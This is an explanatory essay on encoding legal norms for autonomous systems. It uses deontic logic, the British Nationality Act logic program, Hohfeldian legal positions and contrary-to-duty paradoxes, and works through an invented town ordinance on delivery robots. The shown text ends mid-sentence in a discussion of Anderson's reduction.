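# Making autonomous systems follow legal norms: deontic logic and normative multi-agent systems

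## Norms, deontic logic and multi-agent systems: the background

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a delivery robot, a driverless car or a software agent that places orders. The law applies to what such systems do, and someone has to turn legal duties, permissions and prohibitions into a form the system can act on. Three lines of research are relevant to this task. Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation and permission, and its modern form dates back to a 1951 article by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Artificial intelligence and law is the field that builds computer models of statutes and legal argument, and one of its landmarks is a 1980s program for British nationality law. The youngest of the three is the study of normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of interacting agents governed by explicit norms. It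 took shape at a series of workshops from 2005 onwards. More recently, a research programme called legal alignment has taken up the same problem for agents built on language models.

A town ordinance, invented for the purpose, will serve as the running example. It concerns delivery robots and a public square.

- (R1) A delivery robot must not enter the square.
- (R2) A robot that stays outside must keep its siren off.
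- (R3) A robot inside without a permit must sound its siren and leave.
- (R4) A robot with a permit may enter.
- (R5) A council officer's approval counts as a permit.
- (R6) In an emergency closure no robot may enter, permit or not.

The ordinance is short but awkward to formalise. A robot can breach R1 and still have duties. R4 makes an exception to R1, which R6 removes, and R5 does not concern conduct.

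### Why a norm is not a constraint

An engineer can keep robots out of the square by putting bollards around it or by marking it on the robots' maps as an area their software will never route through. Either measure is a constraint, which makes entry impossible. When the council adopted R1, it instead described how robots ought to behave, knowing that some would not comply. A norm such as R1 is a rule about what someone ought to do, ought not to do or may do, or about what counts as what, and it remains in force when someone breaks it.

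In 1993, John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa complained that system specifications mostly ruled out illegal behaviour by definition, which left no way to state what should happen when illegal but possible behaviour occurs. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) quotes this complaint and describes norms as soft constraints, which agents can break. The system therefore has to watch what agents do and respond, for example with a sanction or a reward.

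Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, hold that it makes little sense to talk of a norm where violation is inconceivable. They point out that even the ticket barriers in a metro station, which look like a hard constraint, only make violation rare, because a determined passenger can break them. On many trains there is no barrier, and anyone can board without a ticket, though an inspector may come round.

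The same volume contains a bolder argument, that obligations cannot be built in at all. A fence can stop an agent from doing something, but making it do something means taking over its decisions, which an autonomous agent makes itself. This is right for people but less clearly right for robots, because the manufacturer writes a robot's decision procedure and could build "leave the square" into it. The manufacturer cannot, however, control the rest of the world. A robot may end up in the square because its position sensor is faulty or a passer-by has shoved it across the line, and a designer who assumed entry was impossible will have given it no instructions for being there. R3 supplies those instructions. Logicians call such a rule a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning an obligation that applies because another has been violated.

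### Regulative and constitutive norms

Five of the six rules are regulative norms, which oblige, forbid or permit conduct. An obligation requires an act or outcome, a prohibition is an obligation to refrain, and a permission leaves the agent free to act. Andrighetto and colleagues adopt a scheme from von Wright in which a complete regulative norm has a subject (who), a theme (does what), conditions of application (in what circumstances) and a mood (must, must not or may). In R3, the subject is a delivery robot, the condition is being inside without a permit, the theme is sounding the siren and leaving, and the mood is "must".

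The comparison between norms and constraints fails for permissions. A constraint narrows an agent's options, so an engineer can at least approximate R1 by adding one, but R4 doesn't narrow any options. Boella and colleagues discuss access control, the software that decides who may open which file, and see no obvious way to represent a permission to use a resource as a constraint. R1 and R4 can be combined into a single constraint, "never enter without a permit", but if the council declares an emergency closure or amends one of the two rules, someone has to work out which part of the constraint came from which rule.

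A norm also differs from the obligation it produces. *Normative Systems in Computer Science* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2009) includes keeping norms separate from obligations, prohibitions and permissions among its ten guidelines for the field. R3 is part of the ordinance even when no robot is present, but the obligation to leave exists only when a robot is inside without a permit. Logicians use the term detachment for inferring an obligation that holds now from a conditional obligation and the fact that its condition is met. Much of the difficulty in the field lies in deciding when that inference is safe.

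R5 is a constitutive norm. It has the form "X counts as Y" and requires nothing of anyone. The philosopher John Searle argued that norms of this type build social reality, for example by making a piece of paper count as money or an officer's approval count as a permit. Under such a norm, an act can take effect even if it is forbidden. Andrighetto and colleagues give the case of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, he may be punished, but the couple are still married, because he had the power to marry them even though he lacked permission. Similarly, a council officer who approves a robot against her superiors' instructions may have broken a rule and still have issued a valid permit, and the robot's position under R4 depends on that permit.

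### Von Wright's logic of permission and obligation

The concepts "obligatory, permitted, forbidden" resemble "necessary, possible, impossible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this observation to Islamic thought of the tenth century and to European thought before the fourteenth. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally made the first attempt at a symbolic system in 1926, but it failed. The mathematician Karl Menger showed that Mally's axioms made "A ought to be the case" equivalent to "A is the case", so the system could not represent a broken rule.

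Von Wright (1957), in *Deontic Logic*, the reprint of his 1951 article, took permission as the one undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden. It is "indifferent", a narrower status than permitted, if both the act and its omission are permitted, as with smoking in a smoking compartment. The operators apply to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, and he gave a truth-table method for deciding which formulas are truths of the logic. "Speaking loudly or smoking" is permitted in the reading room exactly when at least one of the two is. There is no such rule for "and", since a person may be free to promise a gift, and free not to give it, yet forbidden to promise it and then not give it.

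Von Wright could not settle by calculation whether an act and its omission might both be forbidden, so he appealed to usage. People seem unwilling to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. From this he derived his Principle of Permission, which states that for any act, at least one of the act and its omission is permitted. The inference is hasty, because two authorities can issue conflicting orders. At the end of the article, von Wright did allow that what is obligatory under one code may be forbidden under another.

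### Standard deontic logic

Later logicians recast the system so that the operators apply to whole propositions ("the robot is in the square") and took obligation as the starting point. The result is standard deontic logic, or SDL, also known as D or KD. Write ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". Op reads "it is obligatory that p", and the other two notions follow by definition:

- Permission: Pp is ¬O¬p (p is permitted if its negation is not obligatory).
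- Prohibition: Fp is O¬p (p is forbidden if its negation is obligatory).

SDL contains all of ordinary propositional logic, including the rule that p and p → q together yield q. To this it adds two axioms and a rule:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq).
- D: Op → ¬O¬p, or equivalently Op → Pp.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is Op.

K lets obligations combine. Here "in" means "the robot is in the square" and "siren" means "its siren is on". Leaving permits aside, R1 becomes O¬in. One natural rendering of R2 is O(¬in → ¬siren). From these two obligations, K yields O¬siren, which means the robot ought to keep its siren off.

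Axiom D, which descends from the Principle of Permission, excludes conflicts by making Op and O¬p incompatible. Statutes can still contain conflicts, so anyone who encodes them in SDL must either resolve the conflicts first or accept a contradiction, from which everything follows.

Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, such as that the robot is either in the square or not in it. Von Wright had not accepted this, because he saw no logical ground for calling a tautologous act obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule mainly as a convenience that places SDL among the well-studied modal logics, and remarks that few "have spilled blood to defend its cogency".

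In standard deontic logic (SDL), whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. If q follows from p, then p → q is a theorem, so necessitation gives O(p → q), and axiom K then gives Op → Oq. SDL therefore derives "the robot ought to stay out or sound its siren" from "the robot ought to stay out". This inference is harmless as long as the original obligation is still taken into account, because driving in with the siren on violates it. The inference is dangerous in a program that selects derived obligations from a list and treats each as a separate goal.

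The usual semantics speaks of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might be. For each world w there is a set of worlds that are ideal from the standpoint of w: everything that is obligatory in w holds in them. Then:

- Op is true in w if p holds in all of those ideal worlds.
- Pp is true in w if p holds in at least one of them.
- Fp is true in w if p holds in none of them.

The only further condition is that every world has at least one ideal world. This condition makes D valid, because if Op and O¬p were both true in w, then p and ¬p would both hold in some ideal world, which is impossible.

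The definition does not require a world to be ideal by its own standard, so Op can be true while p is false. This is how SDL represents a broken norm. Von Wright had already made the corresponding point about acts, that performing one implies nothing about whether it is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The first requirement of a legal norm is that it still applies after being violated, and SDL meets this requirement better than a constraint does. SDL is much worse at guiding the violator. The robot never entered the square in any ideal world, so no ideal world includes a robot that entered and is now making amends, and SDL fails on rules like R3.

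Another worry is whether a logic of norms is possible. On the ordinary account, inference carries truth from premises to conclusion, but a norm such as "keep out of the square" is neither true nor false. Norms therefore seem unable to figure in inferences, yet people reason from rules to duties every day. This problem is called Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who raised it in the 1930s.

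Most deontic logicians have continued despite this problem, with one of several justifications. Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, accepted that norms have no truth value but denied that this rules out a deontic logic. A common way to defend that position is to separate the norm from the statement that the norm is in force. "Keep out" is not true or false, but "under the ordinance, robots must keep out" is, and SDL can be about statements of the second sort. Input/output logic, a later family of systems, does not require norms to have truth values and treats them as rules that turn facts into obligations. Goranko (2020) argues that an adequate formalism must distinguish norms, actions and propositions in its syntax. The dispute matters in practice to someone programming a robot, because a formula such as O¬in may stand for a rule the council enacted or for a conclusion about what this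 robot must do now. An encoding that does not distinguish the two makes it hard to see what an amendment changes.

### The nationality program

The second tradition achieved a lot without deontic operators. In 1957 the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed putting legislation into symbolic logic as an aid to drafting. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, turned a large piece of real legislation into a program that ran on a computer. The group, at Imperial College London, wanted to find out whether the logic behind the programming language Prolog was suitable for expressing and applying statutes. They chose the British Nationality Act 1981 because it was controversial and largely self-contained, and because there was no case law on it yet.

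Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. By December, a self-contained part on the acquisition of citizenship, with about 150 "if … then" rules, was running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules. A user could enter the facts of a case, ask whether the person was a citizen, and get an answer with an explanation.

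How far the result generalizes depends on the choice of statute. Sergot and colleagues describe a good deal of statute law as "basically definitional", and the Nationality Act fits that description because it settles whether someone is a citizen from a birthplace, a date and the status of the parents. R5 does the same kind of work for permits. The provisions that Sadri left out were mostly amendments and repeals of other Acts, offences and the proceedings for them, and decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion. One would expect to find duties and their violation in the provisions on offences. The team aimed to apply rules mechanically to individual cases and disclaimed any attempt to simulate legal reasoning in general. The program therefore shows that a machine can work out a legal status from a long and intricate text, but it offers much weaker evidence about rules for how an agent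 should act.

### Norms among agents

Research on multi-agent systems deals with software that acts in the world, unlike a logic or a program that answers questions about citizenship. The builders of these systems want the system as a whole to behave well without taking away the autonomy of the agents in it, and these two aims are in constant tension. Norms seemed like a way to achieve both, as they more or less do in human societies.

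The field's first definition of a normative multi-agent system came out of a 2005 symposium in Hatfield, England. In such a system, agents can decide whether to follow the explicit norms, and the normative system fixes how far agents may change those norms. In 2007, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and agreed on a second definition, reported in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008). Under this definition, the system has ways to represent, communicate, create, alter and enforce norms, to reason about them, and to detect who has kept or broken them. By the next Dagstuhl seminar, in 2009, the 2005 version was called the "norm-change" definition and the 2007 version the "mechanism design" definition.

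Researchers' interests changed along with the wording. Boella and colleagues call the older view legalistic: norms are imposed from above, and agents mostly obey because of sanctions. In the newer, interactionist view, norms emerge from interactions between agents, and blame or exclusion often serves as the penalty. When the 2007 participants voted on scenarios for future work, more than half preferred social settings such as the virtual world Second Life, and fewer than a fifth chose the electronic marketplaces of earlier research.

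This moved research away from the problem of a robot under a town ordinance, which does not negotiate R1 with its neighbours and has no standing to amend it. The 2007 list is still useful because someone must handle representation, detection and enforcement wherever the norms come from.

A third Dagstuhl seminar, in 2012, brought together about forty specialists and led to the 2013 volume by Andrighetto and colleagues. The volume adds a social definition to the other two. Under this definition, norms should be contextual (they apply only in some situations), prescriptive (those who know a rule also know that they can be held to account under it) and followable. A norm is followable if the agent is physically able both to comply and not to comply. R3 is not followable for a robot stranded in the square with a flat battery.

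Three definitions in seven years suggest that researchers had not yet agreed on the field's subject. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, the report of the 2012 seminar, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2012) acknowledged that many researchers were developing concepts and applications ad hoc because the field lacked a unified theory. Researchers could at least meet logicians at the biennial DEON conference, which exists to link the formal study of norms with computer science, artificial intelligence and law. Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) edited its sixteenth proceedings, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*.

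One disagreement from these seminars, over what "explicit norms" means, affects how to build a law-abiding machine. The strong reading requires the norms to be present as such both in the system and in the agents, in a form the agents can reason about, while the weak reading requires only that they appear in the system's specification. The 2013 volume leans towards the strong reading, because otherwise any design requirement would count as a norm, but grants that the weak one can suit checking whether a system complies. A delivery robot could hold R1 to R6 in memory and consult them at the edge of the square, or it could hold none of them and its makers could use the ordinance only in the tests they run before releasing it.

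## Deciding which parts of a law need deontic logic

Before a delivery robot or its testers can use the ordinance, someone has to write its six rules in a formal language and decide whether that language needs operators for obligation and permission. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have argued over this since the 1980s. The two camps are closer than they seem. Marek Sergot led the work on the nationality program, which has no deontic operators, and six years later co-wrote the best-known argument for using them.

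### How the nationality program worked

Under section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act, a person born in the United Kingdom once the Act is in force is a citizen if either parent, at the time of the birth, is a citizen or has settled in the country. In simplified notation, Sergot and colleagues encoded it like this:

```
acquires_citizenship(X, D) if born_in_UK(X, D),
                              on_or_after_1_Jan_1983(D),
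                              qualifying_parent(X, D).
qualifying_parent(X, D)    if parent(Z, X), citizen(Z, D).
qualifying_parent(X, D)    if parent(Z, X), settled_in_UK(Z, D).
```

X is the child, Z a parent and D the date of birth. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. Two rules with the same conclusion are alternative ways of reaching it.

Prolog applies such rules backwards, from conclusion to conditions. In the team's sample session, a user asks whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program finds a rule that concludes citizenship and treats each of its conditions as a new question. It asks the user for the facts that no rule can supply, which here are when Peter was born (3 May 1983), whether he was born in the UK (yes) and who his father is (William). William's citizenship follows from another section, which covers people who held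 the older citizenship of the UK and Colonies. The program then confirms that Peter was a citizen, and lists the rules it used if the user types "how".

Under the Act, such a person "shall be" a citizen. "Shall" often signals a duty, but here nobody has to do anything and nobody can disobey. A child who meets the conditions is a citizen. Since what ought to be the case cannot differ from what is the case, an operator for "ought" would add nothing. This is why the method suits a statute that mostly defines a status.

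The method had trouble with negation, not with duties. It handles exceptions by negation as failure, which treats "not P" as true when every attempt to prove P fails. This works for section 11, where a general rule applies unless the next subsection blocks it, but it works badly for the provision on abandoned babies. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". A program that treats failure to prove that a parent qualifies as proof that neither does will deny citizenship to a baby whose parents are unknown, the very case the provision is meant to cover. The team worked around this by having the user supply the negative facts directly.

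Section 3(4) lets the Secretary of State read a twelve-month limit as six years. Sergot and colleagues had less difficulty with it than they expected. The clause permits the minister to use discretion, but to work out who is a citizen, they only needed a second rule with the extra condition that the minister has decided to allow the longer limit. The right encoding of a clause can therefore depend on who will use the program.

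### The case for leaving the operators out

Morris (2020), in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, lists seven features that a tool for automating legal services should have: affordability, ease of use, explanations, and support for uncertainty, time, past cases and defeasibility (the ability of one rule to give way to another). The list does not include deontic operators. As a trial, Morris encoded the Canadian copyright rules behind a 2007 Supreme Court decision and had the program generate a wide range of situations. It found three in which the law would produce the court's result, including the facts of the actual case. Copyright law contains many prohibitions, but the program could treat them much like definitions because it only had to classify conduct.

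An unsigned review of the 2021 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, *ICAIL 2021*, questions the need for deontic operators more bluntly. The reviewer calls defeasibility "absolutely critical" for real-world use but has yet to see why deontic operators are desirable for the person doing the encoding. The criticism concerns Turnip, a language that implements defeasible deontic logic (a rule-based logic of obligations and permissions in which stronger rules defeat weaker ones). Turnip has a category of "perdurant achievement obligation", roughly a duty to do something by a deadline that remains in force after the deadline passes. The reviewer wondered whether it would be easier to write down what happens on a breach.

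The emphasis on exceptions comes from how legislators draft laws. They often state a general rule in one section and make an exception to it in another that begins "despite section 1". In *Scasp*, a thread on a Prolog forum, Morris explained how to tag each conclusion with its section and declare separately which section overrides which. R4 would then have its own code, and R1's code would not change when the council added another exception. Morris concedes that the method becomes very slow when applied to a whole statute.

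Prohibitions addressed to officials can also be written as an ordinary program. Under section 40 of the Nationality Act, the Secretary of State "may by order deprive" certain people of citizenship, but under subsection (5) he shall not do so unless he is satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, reads subsection (5) as an integrity constraint, a database term for a statement that must hold in every state of the data. If A is the deprivation and C is the minister's being satisfied, the constraint is "not (A and not C)". Kowalski then replaces the constraint with ordinary rules by adding C to the conditions of every rule that concludes A, so that "A if B" becomes "A if B and C".

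The conversion makes breaches impossible to represent. Before it, an improper deprivation shows up as an inconsistency, but afterwards the rules never yield a deprivation without C. The converted rules suit a program that advises the minister before he acts, but not one that must deal with an order he has already signed. Kowalski left open whether positive obligations could also be constraints. Much later, Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, proposed that p is obligatory when it is true in all the best ways of satisfying a set of goals. The underlying logic still has no modal operator, but their proposal brings back the ranking of outcomes as better or worse, which is much of what deontic logicians wanted.

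In *Legal Representation and Reasoning in Practice*, Batsakis, Baryannis and colleagues compared the two approaches by encoding the same product licence in three systems. The licence forbids publishing an evaluation without approval and gives a licensee who does so 24 hours to remove it. Only one system had deontic operators, so in the other two they wrote the duties into predicate names, such as "obl_remove". All three systems gave the same answer for a licensee who had published without approval: the licensee may still use the product, must not publish or comment, and must remove the material.

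So the operators were not needed to get the right result, but Batsakis and colleagues still judged the deontic version easier, quicker and less error-prone to write. They did not measure this, and one of them, Guido Governatori, had helped develop the logic. Their judgment is easy to believe, though, because without the operators a computer treats "obl_publish" and "obl_not_publish" as unrelated names, and the team had to declare by hand that they conflict.

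### Jones and Sergot's criterion

Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, a later version of their 1992 paper, argue that deontic logic "in some form or other" matters as soon as one has to make explicit the difference between the ideal and the actual. They do not recommend a particular system. According to Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues, in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Jones and Sergot conceded in the 1992 paper that many parts of the law can be represented well enough without deontic operators, and that words like "must" are an unreliable guide to which parts those are. Governatori and colleagues also note that the Italian criminal code mostly expresses its prohibitions without such words, in the form "whoever does … is punished with …".

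Jones and Sergot ask two questions about each provision instead of going by its wording. Can anyone violate it in a meaningful sense? If so, does the violation produce a new state of affairs that the system has to represent for its purposes? Deontic operators are justified when both answers are yes. The second answer depends on what the system is for as well as on the text, which explains how Morris can encode copyright law without deontic operators.

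Their main example was the library regulations at Imperial College. *A Method for the Development of Legal Knowledge Systems* (Visser, van Kralingen and Bench-Capon, 1997) reproduces them. Borrowers must complete a form for each volume, return books by the date due and keep within their allowance, which is 6 books for undergraduates, 10 for postgraduates and 20 for academic staff. The library does not issue books to anyone who has one overdue.

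The duty to return books passes both tests, since borrowers can break it and a breach stops further loans. Yet an ordinary program can handle this duty without deontic logic. It can define a book as overdue when it is on loan past its due date, and allow another loan only if the borrower has nothing overdue. Since the program can represent the breach as an ordinary fact, the criterion for using deontic logic seems a little too broad.

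The no-issue rule is harder. Suppose a librarian lends a book to a student who already has one overdue. If the rule is part of the program's definition of a loan, it follows that the book is not on loan and the student need never return it. If the rule is an integrity constraint, the record of the loan contradicts it, and someone has to delete one of them. In fact, the librarian made a loan she should not have made, and the student must return the book. A program can represent this only if it distinguishes what ought to have happened from what did happen.

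Visser and colleagues did this with little formal machinery. They modelled the regulations in a Prolog-style notation for a system that would read a description of events and list who had breached which rule. Each rule became a record with a slot for its "legal modality" (ought, ought not, may or can), and a predicate linked people to the norms they had breached. They also found that the rule on allowances was ambiguous. It might bind the borrower, the librarian, or both, so it is unclear who is at fault when an undergraduate has seven books.

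The modality in that model is a label, with no general logic behind it. Jones and Sergot also discussed a rudimentary deontic logic that is not much richer. In it, "ought A" can stand beside "not A" without contradiction, "permitted A" follows from "ought A", and nothing else follows. The disagreement is therefore about how much logic the labels need. A system that only reports breaches needs very little, but an agent deciding what to do after a breach needs more, because it has to work out which duties still hold and whether it can meet them together. Few builders seem to have reached that stage. Governatori and colleagues counted 19 articles using deontic logic in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* since 1992, only four of which described actual applications.

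### Duties, liberties, powers and liabilities

The word "may" can also have different legal meanings, which the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished in the 1910s. He analysed legal positions as relations between two parties, so each position has a counterpart.

Under section 1(3) of the Nationality Act, some children who were not citizens at birth are entitled to registration if a parent later becomes a citizen or settles. This entitlement is a claim, and it corresponds to the official's duty to register the child. If the official refuses, the child has a claim but no citizenship, so the ideal and the actual can differ even in this definitional statute.

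A liberty is the absence of a duty to refrain. R4 gives the operator of a robot with a permit a liberty to send it in, so the council has no claim that the robot stay out. However, R4 does not require anyone to make way for the robot, so a market stall blocking the entrance would not breach the rule.

A power is the ability to change someone's legal position by an act. Its counterpart is a liability, which Mingdong He's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *He on a Hohfeldian Analysis of AI Governance* (2026) explains as being open to such a change without having done anything wrong. He uses these concepts to separate AI regulations that impose fixed duties from licensing schemes, which give an agency a power over researchers. R5 creates a small licensing scheme, in which the officer's approval ends the operator's duty to keep the robot out.

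A person can have a power without the corresponding permission, or the permission without the power. The priest and the council officer of the previous section had a power they lacked permission to use, so using it was wrongful but still had legal effect. Any passer-by is permitted to tell a robot that it is welcome in the square, but this has no legal effect because the passer-by lacks the power. Visser and colleagues therefore reserve "may" for permissions and "can" for powers.

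In section 40, "may" confers a power, but subsection (5) could either limit that power or impose a duty on the minister when he uses it. Suppose he signs an order without being satisfied about the public good. If subsection (5) limits the power, the order is void and the person is still a citizen. If it imposes a duty, the person has lost citizenship and the minister has acted wrongly. Kowalski adds C to the conditions, which gives the first result. A programmer who does this settles a legal question, perhaps without noticing. Standard deontic logic would not have helped, because its permission operator means only that an act is not forbidden. Powers need a theory of "counts as", which belongs with the design of multi-agent systems.

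### Sorting the ordinance

An encoder can now go through the ordinance rule by rule, ignoring the verbs and asking what each provision does:

1. If it settles what something is or counts as, it is a definition.
2. If it lets one person's act change another's legal position, it confers a power.
3. If someone can break it, it imposes a duty, and the encoder should ask what the system must do differently after a breach.
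4. If it only lifts a duty, it is a permission.

| Rule | Kind | Is a plain rule enough? | What a plain rule loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: keep out | Duty | Yes for a gate that decides whom to admit; no for a robot already inside | The duty, which either disappears or contradicts the facts once a robot is in |
| R2: siren off outside | Duty | Yes, to flag a siren sounding outside | The link to R1: a fully compliant robot is both outside and silent |
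| R3: sound siren and leave | Duty after a breach | Only as a label such as "must_leave" | The fact that leaving is second best to never having entered |
| R4: permit holders may enter | Permission | Yes, as an exception to R1 | The difference between entry the council has allowed and entry it has merely not forbidden |
| R5: approval counts as a permit | Definition and power | Yes, for the robot | Whether the officer had permission to approve |
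| R6: emergency closure | Duty | Yes, as an exception to R4 | The breach, if a robot enters anyway |

R5 appears under two kinds because its definition of a permit also gives officers the power to create one. The robot needs only the definition. A program that audits council officers, or a software agent that issues approvals on the council's behalf, would also need to represent when an officer has permission to use that power.

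R6 can be encoded more simply than R1 because of a gap in the drafting. R3 applies only to robots without a permit, so a robot with a permit that enters the square during a closure breaks R6 but has no duty to leave. As the ordinance stands, R6 needs only a flag that records the breach. If the council wants such a robot to leave, it has to amend R3, and the encoder should ask the council before writing that duty into the code.

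## Working out what is owed after a violation

A robot that has driven into the square without a permit has to decide whether to sound its siren. R2 requires the siren to be off outside the square, and R3 requires it to be on inside. A person reading the ordinance sees at once that the robot should not have entered but, since it has, must sound the siren. In standard deontic logic (SDL), the same rules lead to a contradiction. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the classic example of this problem in 1963.

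### Chisholm's paradox

Chisholm's example concerns a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) report wide agreement that, in a formal version, the four sentences must be consistent and none may follow from the others.

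The ordinance has the same structure. Let e stand for "the robot enters the square" and s for "its siren is on", and suppose the robot has no permit. R3 also tells the robot to leave, but that part can wait. The derivation in SDL runs as follows:

1. O¬e (R1)
2. O(¬e → ¬s) (R2)
3. e → Os (R3)
4. e (the fact)
5. O¬e → O¬s (from 2, by axiom K)
6. O¬s (from 1 and 5)
7. Os (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬s (from 7, by axiom D)

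Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other.

Lines 2 and 3 look like the source of the problem, because the O governs the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half in line 3. There are two ways to make the lines match, and both fail.

- Write R3 as O(e → s). The set is now consistent, but ¬e → (e → s) is a theorem of propositional logic, so the new R3 already follows from O¬e. So does O(e → ¬s), its opposite in spirit. Lines 5 and 6 still go through, which means that the robot's only instruction about its siren is to keep it off.
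- Write R2 as ¬e → O¬s. Since e is true, this conditional is true whatever its second half says, so R2 follows from the fact that the robot entered. The robot does get Os alongside O¬e, which looks right. But those two obligations together mean that in every ideal world the robot is outside the square with its siren sounding, in breach of R2.

Putting "necessarily" in front of both conditionals, as in □(¬e → O¬s) and □(e → Os), removes the redundancy but not the noisy ideal world. This fix also depends on how the council drafted the rules. If R1 and R2 were a single rule, "stay out and keep your siren off", that rule would yield O¬s directly in SDL, and the conflict with R3 would return.

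Another common response is to specify in the formulas when each thing happens. Pigozzi and van der Torre grant that this resolves many of these examples, but they think it misses the point, and they cite a version with no sequence of events. In it, there ought to be no dog; if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign; if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign; and there is a dog. The siren rule is like the sign rule, because the duty to sound the siren lasts exactly as long as the robot is in the square.

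### Factual and deontic detachment

Write O(A|B) for "A is obligatory given B", leaving open for now what that means exactly. There are two ways to get from such a conditional obligation to a plain one:

- Factual detachment: from O(A|B) and B, infer OA.
- Deontic detachment: from O(A|B) and OB, infer OA.

Factual detachment derives Os from R3 and the fact e, while deontic detachment derives O¬s from R2 and the obligation O¬e. The paradox comes from accepting both kinds of detachment without restriction.

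Factual and deontic detachment are both hard to give up. Without factual detachment, an agent can't derive its current duties from the rules and the facts. Deontic detachment is useful for planning because it lets a robot waiting at the edge of the square work out that it ought to stay out and therefore ought to keep its siren off. But this inference goes wrong if the robot has already broken the first obligation by entering the square, because R2 applies to robots that stay outside.

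Working out what is owed can also go wrong before any violation. Pigozzi and van der Torre borrow an example from the logician David Makinson in which John owes Peter $1,000, and Peter must give John a receipt if John pays. John's duty to pay does not by itself mean that Peter must hand over the receipt now.

*Detachment in Normative Systems* (Parent and van der Torre, 2017) discusses a restricted form called aggregative deontic detachment. From O¬e and O(¬s|¬e) it yields O(¬e ∧ ¬s), where ∧ means "and", but not O¬s by itself. The robot ought to be both outside and silent, and this does not contradict Os as long as the logic never splits the combined obligation into separate ones. To prevent that split, the logic must give up the SDL principle that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. If the council enacts "stay out and keep your siren off" as one rule, it has not,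 in this logic, required anyone to stay out. That is hard to accept for legislation, where one sentence often contains several duties.

### Dyadic deontic logic

SDL sorts worlds into ideal and not ideal, so it cannot represent one bad situation as worse than another. In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed ranking worlds instead. In dyadic deontic logic, O(A|B) is true when A holds in all the best B-worlds, those at least as good as every other B-world. The ranking must be transitive, and every condition that can be true must have at least one best world. OA is short for O(A|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology.

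The four sentences become:

- R1: O(¬e|⊤). The best worlds of all have the robot outside.
- R2: O(¬s|¬e). The best worlds with the robot outside are silent.
- R3: O(s|e). The best worlds with the robot inside have the siren on.
- The fact: e.

The following ranking, from best to worst, makes all the sentences true, so they are consistent: outside and silent, outside and sounding, inside and sounding, inside and silent. None of the sentences follows from the rest, and R2 and R3 have the same form. If the council later adds that a robot inside with a broken siren must flash its lights, the encoder only has to subdivide the lowest rank.

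The ordinance settles only part of the ranking. Being outside the square with the siren silent must rank first, and being inside with it sounding must rank above being inside with it silent, but R1 to R3 don't determine how bad it is to sound a siren outside the square.

Deontic detachment is valid in this logic. The robot stays outside in the best worlds overall, so these are also the best of the worlds where it is outside, and in them it is silent. Factual detachment is not valid, because Os is a claim about the best worlds overall, and driving into the square doesn't change which worlds those are. So the logic avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't give the robot a plain obligation to sound its siren. As an extra step, the builder has to collect the facts that nobody can change any more, put them in the place of B, and ask what is obligatory given B. This fits Hansson's aim to "make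 the best out of the sad circumstances". But the logic doesn't determine which facts are beyond change, such as whether a robot with one wheel over the line can still reverse.

Every best e-world is an e-world, so O(e|e) is always true. Given that the robot has entered, entering is therefore "obligatory", and the obligations conditional on e don't show that R1 was breached. For the same reason, the second half of R3, "leave", can't be written as O(¬e|e). Parent and van der Torre suggest using separate atoms for the present and the next moment. If e₁ means that the robot is inside now and e₂ means that it is inside a moment later, the duty to leave is O(¬e₂|e₁).

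### Anderson's reduction

In 1958, the American logician Alan Ross Anderson tried to replace the special logic of obligation with the ordinary logic of necessity (□) and possibility (◇), plus one constant, V, for "a violation has occurred". He defined OA as □(¬A → V), which means that, necessarily, if A fails, there is a violation. His one extra axiom is ◇¬V, which means that violations can be avoided. Axiom D follows from it, because if a violation resulted both from A's failing and from A's holding, there would be no way to avoid one.

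The four sentences now read:

1. □(e → V)
2. □((¬e ∧ s) → V)
3. e → □(¬s → V)
4. e

By lines 1 and 2, if the siren sounds, there is a violation whether the robot is inside or outside, so □(s → V). By lines 3 and 4, there is also a violation if the siren is silent, so □(¬s → V). A violation is therefore unavoidable, which the axiom rules out. The paradox remains because Anderson's definition translates SDL without changing its principles. Moving the □ in line 3 to the front, to give □((e ∧ ¬s) → V), does not help, because that formula already follows from line 1.

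The translation does suggest a repair, which is to give every rule its own constant. R1 becomes □(e → V₁), R2 becomes □((¬e ∧ s) → V₂), and R3 becomes □((e ∧ ¬s) → V₃). These are consistent with e, and none follows from the others. If violations occur only where a rule produces one, the four possible situations look like this:

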